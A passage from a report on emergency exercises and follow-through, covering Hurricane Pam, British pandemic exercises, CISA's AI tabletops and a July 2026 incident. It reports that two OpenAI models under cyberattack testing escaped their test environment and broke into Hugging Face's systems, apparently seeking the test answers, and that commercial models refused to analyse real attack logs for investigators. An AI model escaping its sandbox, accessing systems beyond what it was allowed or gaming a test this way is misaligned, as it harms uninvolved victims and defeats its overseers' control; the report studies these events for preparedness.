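| An extra test before the exercise, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two results | 41 |
| Three tests afterwards, with a correlation of 0.5 between an agency's results | 43 |
| Three tests afterwards, with a correlation of 0.2 | 30 |

The low correlation in the last row is plausible. In Borchers and colleagues' exercises, lasting differences between teams accounted for about 20% of the variation in whether they reached a milestone. However, results from separate surprise tests of whole agencies could easily be more strongly correlated.

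Each extra test is also a small exercise, so it can affect the results. A test beforehand would give the comparison group some practice, and after the first surprise test, staff may treat every strange email as another one. Researchers could reduce these problems by spacing the tests months apart, using different events and not telling staff which messages were tests until the trial ends.

Several countries could also run the same trial with 20 or 30 agencies each and pool the results. They would first need to agree on the messages, the timing and what counts as a correct escalation. Until the results were pooled, no country should announce that exercises don't work just because its own trial found no significant difference.

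Comparing AI-assisted exercises with conventional ones would require far more agencies, because the difference is likely to be smaller. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation requires almost 400 agencies per group. A more practical first study would use student teams on a platform that already records every action, give half of them an exercise that a language model wrote and adjudicated, and test all of them a few months later on an incident written by people.

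## Emergencies that had been rehearsed before they happened

Nobody has run such a trial yet, so people who argue about the value of exercises usually point to disasters that officials had rehearsed. These cases are good evidence of what happens to an exercise's recommendations afterward, but much weaker evidence of whether the exercise helped.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought about 300 officials to Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm pushed water over the New Orleans levees, more than a million people left their homes, and around 60,000 died. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded roughly 80% of the city and killed more than a thousand people.

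The officials used the exercise to write parts of a real response plan, including search and rescue, shelter and medical care. Some of this work helped during Katrina, when rescuers took people by boat to the nearest dry ground, as the plan proposed. But the next step required buses, and nobody had settled where these would come from. FEMA had put off follow-up workshops for lack of money, and the transport plan was still unfinished when Katrina struck. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2006 that officials had only partly implemented the lessons of Pam.

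In the scenario, water flowed over the levees, but in Katrina several of them broke. This error mattered less than the missing buses, because people in a flooded city need transport either way.

### Three British exercises before Covid-19

The British record is unusually detailed, because a public inquiry could demand minutes, emails and testimony. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) lists 13 key exercises on epidemics between 2003 and 2018. Three of them, held within 20 months, had very different results:

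| Exercise | What officials rehearsed | What they concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola surge exercise, March 2015 | Ebola patients arriving at four specialist centres | The centres could cope with one patient, but several at once would cause serious problems | A new programme, including four centres for dangerous airborne diseases with two beds each |
| Exercise Alice, February 2016 | An outbreak of the coronavirus MERS that grows from three patients to 50 | 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing | The health department never assigned the actions, and completed only some of them |
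| Exercise Cygnus, October 2016 | The seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic | 22 lessons | 14 lessons still incomplete in June 2020 |

Cygnus was the largest of the three. It lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local bodies and six prisons. In the scenario, up to half the population would catch the virus, and 200,000 to 400,000 people would die. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The organisers' report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

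The Inquiry's account of the next three years shows how a recommendation can get lost even after ministers have discussed it:

1. In February 2017, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza. It agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic, and more radical ways to limit the spread of a virus. The minutes do not mention the main conclusion of Cygnus.
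2. In March, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Its work plan left out all three of the ideas that ministers had just agreed to pursue.
3. In August, the official in charge of civil emergencies warned that the health department had not committed enough staff and money.
4. The board missed its original deadline of early 2018. It then did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for the possibility of leaving the European Union without a deal.
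5. The ministers' committee never met again after February 2017, so it could not notice that the work had stopped.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because it provided a structure to get things done. By January 2020 the board had finished some of its work, including a draft emergency law and part of the planning for large numbers of deaths, but not the plans to expand hospital and social care. Scotland had done better, with eight of the 22 recommendations incomplete.

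Even a perfect response to Cygnus would have left large gaps in Britain's preparedness. Because the scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, the players never had to decide how to stop the virus at the start. No British exercise before Covid-19 tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Officials had also planned almost entirely for influenza.

Alice came closer to what the country needed in early 2020. Its participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak in 2015, and whether Britain might isolate people in hotels. They asked for a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation, but the health department completed neither. In September 2020 the department admitted that if it had understood the Asian response earlier, it might have been able to start building a testing system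 sooner.

Other organisations could not take up the work because they did not know about it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and did not learn until the autumn of 2022 that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive said that councils would have changed their plans if they had known quarantine might be important.

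### An American exercise with little time to act on it

The US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment. A draft report recorded these problems in October 2019. The first confirmed American case of Covid-19 came three months later.

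All of these problems returned in 2020. No government could have built factories for protective equipment in three months, but it could have settled which agency was in charge, and its failure to do so is fairer to criticize. The British government, however, had more than three years to act after Cygnus.

### CISA's exercises and its playbook

In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first exercise on an AI security incident, a four-hour session at Microsoft's offices with more than 50 experts. OpenAI was among the companies that took part. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to call at each company, and the companies work out whom to call in government.

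According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to examine how companies respond to such incidents and what information they could share. It used a second exercise to test a draft of its incident playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Testing a draft is good practice because people can find faults while it is still easy to change. CISA had planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024 but released it in January 2025, as a guide to sharing information voluntarily.

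Compared with Cygnus, that is excellent follow-through. But finishing a playbook is easier than making sure people use it. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, praises CISA's exercise but calls "information sharing" too broad a problem. Lucas wants organisers to ask which facts a particular company lacks, and what another company would gain by supplying them.

It is unclear whether anyone has used the playbook in a real incident. Hugging Face, policy researchers and a co-author of a post-mortem have all described the July 2026 break-in without mentioning it. There is also no clear public evidence that the playbook has been updated. CISA and international partners issued guidance on AI agents in May 2026, as Forkast reported, but that is a separate document.

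### Ten days in July 2026

The break-in was the first publicly known case in which AI models attacked an uninvolved company from start to finish without a person directing them. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, and Hugging Face's own disclosure give these dates:

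| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | The models begin trying to escape from OpenAI's test environment |
| 11 to 13 July | They break into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing which model carried it out |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

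In the Friday exercise, the AI company learns of the break-in within two hours. A more realistic version would begin with a stranger's phone call, or a news report about an attack that nobody at the company connects with its own test.

Hugging Face caught the attack with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Several weak signals together showed that something was wrong. Writing for the security training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, says that each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation by itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the attackers spread through the company's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen that weekend.

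Attribution took much longer than detection. On 16 July, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model without any. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. The missing information was in OpenAI's records, which Hugging Face could not access.

It is harder to judge how well the companies notified others. Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public within days. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask when and how OpenAI told Hugging Face. They also want to know whether OpenAI had rules about informing its leadership, the victim and the government, and whether anyone followed them. Since state laws probably did not require a report, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first statement and promised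 a fuller account in the coming weeks.

### What RAND's players had asked for

RAND published its report on "Robot Insurgency", an exercise in which AI agents attack American infrastructure, less than nine months before the July incident. The players wanted fast attribution, information from companies and a plan prepared before the crisis. The July incident was far smaller, with no known deaths, but it raised the same three needs.

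In RAND's exercise, players learn who attacked them one week into the scenario. Hugging Face found out ten days after the attack on it began, from OpenAI, the company responsible. Government analysts with better tools might have identified the models sooner, but it would probably have been faster and cheaper for OpenAI to do a quick check of its own test.

For Hugging Face, the delay mattered less than RAND's exercise would suggest. The company closed the weakness, cancelled stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines. Smith and colleagues would count these as "no-regret" responses because they made sense whoever the attacker was. Knowing who the attacker was would have mattered more if the attack had continued, because only OpenAI could have shut down the models at their source. Until OpenAI knew, it also had no reason to look for other victims.

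The players had recognised that the government could see little of what an AI was doing and would have to rely on the owners of the affected networks for information. This was true in July, but OpenAI, the most important owner, did not yet know it had anything to report. A legal duty to share information would not have helped before 18 July, because OpenAI first needed better monitoring.

Hugging Face contained the attack, so its preparations were at least adequate. But Lee argues that most response plans wrongly assume that an attacker like this one will pause between stages, tire of failing, and leave genuine evidence. The models had scattered pieces of test code that looked like malicious software, and Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell the test code from real malware.

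In most exercise scenarios, logs are either accurate or deliberately deceptive. Designers should also give players evidence that an AI has made up without meaning to deceive anyone.

None of this shows that RAND's exercise influenced the response. Employees of two companies made the important decisions in July, not the officials and analysts RAND had invited. The exercise may have correctly identified what was missing without including anyone who could supply it.

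### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and wanted AI to help reconstruct what they had done. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. Using the model, the investigators did in hours work that would usually have taken days.

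RAND's exercise came close to raising this problem. In all four runs, some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted a playbook for developing and deploying it quickly. Smith and colleagues do not mention that a commercial model might refuse to help. CISA's published objectives do not mention it either, though it may have come up in the discussions or in a company's private exercise.

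A tabletop exercise could easily miss a model's refusal to analyse attack logs. If the head of security says "we'll have a model analyse the logs", the facilitator will probably accept this because it sounds competent. To discover the refusal, somebody has to give a real attack log to the model the company intends to use. This drill would take an afternoon, and an organiser could add it to any tabletop exercise by asking the player to do it on the spot.

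Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable replacement model that they can run themselves. Running their own model also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data within the company. Lee agrees, and does not think a procedure for requesting an exception from an AI company is an adequate substitute. Covino and colleagues instead propose giving government agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure special access to the strongest models.

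The two approaches can complement each other. Special access may provide a better model, but it fails if the internet connection is down or the request goes unanswered on a Saturday night. A local model avoids those problems but needs expensive hardware and people who know how to run it. Hugging Face has the hardware and the people, but many hospitals and logistics firms do not. The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, since the same safeguards may stop an actual attacker.

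### Why these cases can't prove an effect

Measuring what the Hurricane Pam exercise achieved would require comparing Katrina with the same storm in a Louisiana that had never held the exercise. More people might have died without the boat plan, or rescuers might have improvised the same plan. The Inquiry believes the UK would have been "far better prepared" for Covid-19 if it had acted on its exercises. This judgement is plausible and based on a great deal of evidence, but it isn't a measurement, and it concerns acting on the recommendations rather than holding the exercises.

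The choice of cases is also biased toward disasters that went badly, because those are the ones governments hold inquiries into. If officials discover during an exercise that they lack a generator, buy one, and then get through a storm without trouble, there will probably be no inquiry or newspaper article. The Manchester bombing, described earlier, is one of the few cases that people remember because the rehearsal seemed to help.

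People also look for the exercise after they know what the disaster was. Suppose that each of Britain's 13 exercises had an independent 10% chance of resembling the next epidemic closely enough to seem prophetic. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 75%.

A government that rehearses often will usually appear to have been warned about an emergency. The relevant exercise stands out in hindsight, but beforehand officials have a dozen reports and no way to know which one will matter.

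Comparing countries does not solve the problem. South Korea detected its first Covid-19 cases early and responded quickly, with laboratories and hospital beds it had built up after MERS. But MERS was a real outbreak, and a finance ministry may be more willing to fund preparations after a real outbreak than after an exercise. Even real emergencies do not always have this effect. The Inquiry found that the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 gave British governments a false sense of security.

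Such cases are more useful for following a single recommendation from start to finish. An exercise can improve a response only if somebody acts on what the players learned, or if the players remember it. The department never wrote the briefing paper on South Korea, so the paper cannot have helped anyone in 2020. If it had, researchers could have asked who read the paper and what they did differently. The answers would not prove that the exercise saved lives, but they could rule out many claims that it did.

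### An owner, a budget and a deadline

Most of these recommendations failed at a dull stage, after everyone had agreed with them and before anyone had done the work:

| Recommendation | Owner | Money or staff | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange transport after a hurricane (Pam) | Unsettled | Too little for the follow-up workshops | Missed: the plan was unfinished when Katrina struck |
| Write a paper on South Korea's response (Alice) | None | None assigned | None recorded |
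| Prepare for a severe influenza pandemic (Cygnus) | A board led by two departments | Too little, then diverted to Brexit | Early 2018, missed |
| Publish an AI incident playbook (CISA) | CISA | Enough to finish it | End of 2024, missed by about two weeks |

Cygnus shows that giving work an owner and a deadline does not ensure that it gets done. The board's work had both, but the people who were supposed to supervise the board had stopped meeting. When officials needed staff for something more urgent, nobody senior had to take responsibility for abandoning the work. Preparing to leave the EU did help the government in some ways, including by giving it larger stocks of medicines and about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy in the pandemic. The Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without those preparations.

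A task also has to be worth completing. The Inquiry criticised governments for producing lengthy plans and guidance instead of the capacity to deal with an outbreak. "Be able to test 100,000 people a day by March" is harder to mark as complete than "Review the testing strategy", because someone can check whether the target was met.

The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the plans for it. It also recommended that after any civil emergency exercise, governments publish a report within three months and, within six, an action plan stating who will do what. They should keep these documents in one archive so that new officials do not have to relearn the lessons. Every three years, each government should report to its legislature on the risks it faces, its progress on earlier recommendations and its timetable for completing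 the rest.

The UK has acted on part of this. Exercise Pegasus involved thousands of people and covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic, so unlike Cygnus it included the first weeks of an outbreak. A health minister said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), that live participation ended on 5 November 2025. The government planned a further phase on recovery for the summer of 2026.

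The full report on Pegasus may miss its three-month deadline. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* uses early findings from the exercise but says that the full report is due in winter 2026. If the three months began when the first three phases ended, the report was due in early February 2026. If they began after the recovery phase, a report in winter could be roughly on time. The recommendation does not say how to treat an exercise with a gap of several months in the middle, so a government can choose the more convenient reading. The new strategy replaces the one from 2011. That update was one of the tasks left over from Cygnus and took more than nine years.

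The government tracks its promises to the Inquiry on a public dashboard, where in June 2025 it marked the recommendation on reports to legislatures as closed (UK Government, 2025). The dashboard makes it harder to drop a task unnoticed, but "closed" can mean that officials have changed something, written something or decided to do nothing more. It would be better to close a recommendation only after repeating the part of the exercise that exposed the problem.

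Companies can apply the same rule to the lessons of July. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which appeared less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, sorts its advice into what a head of security can do in a week, a month and a quarter, according to Lee. It also recommends naming a person responsible for each AI agent and deciding in advance who may shut it down. For the replacement model, the company should pay for the hardware, name someone to maintain it and set a date for installing it. On a weekend soon after that date, a colleague who did not install the model should try using it to analyse an old attack log.
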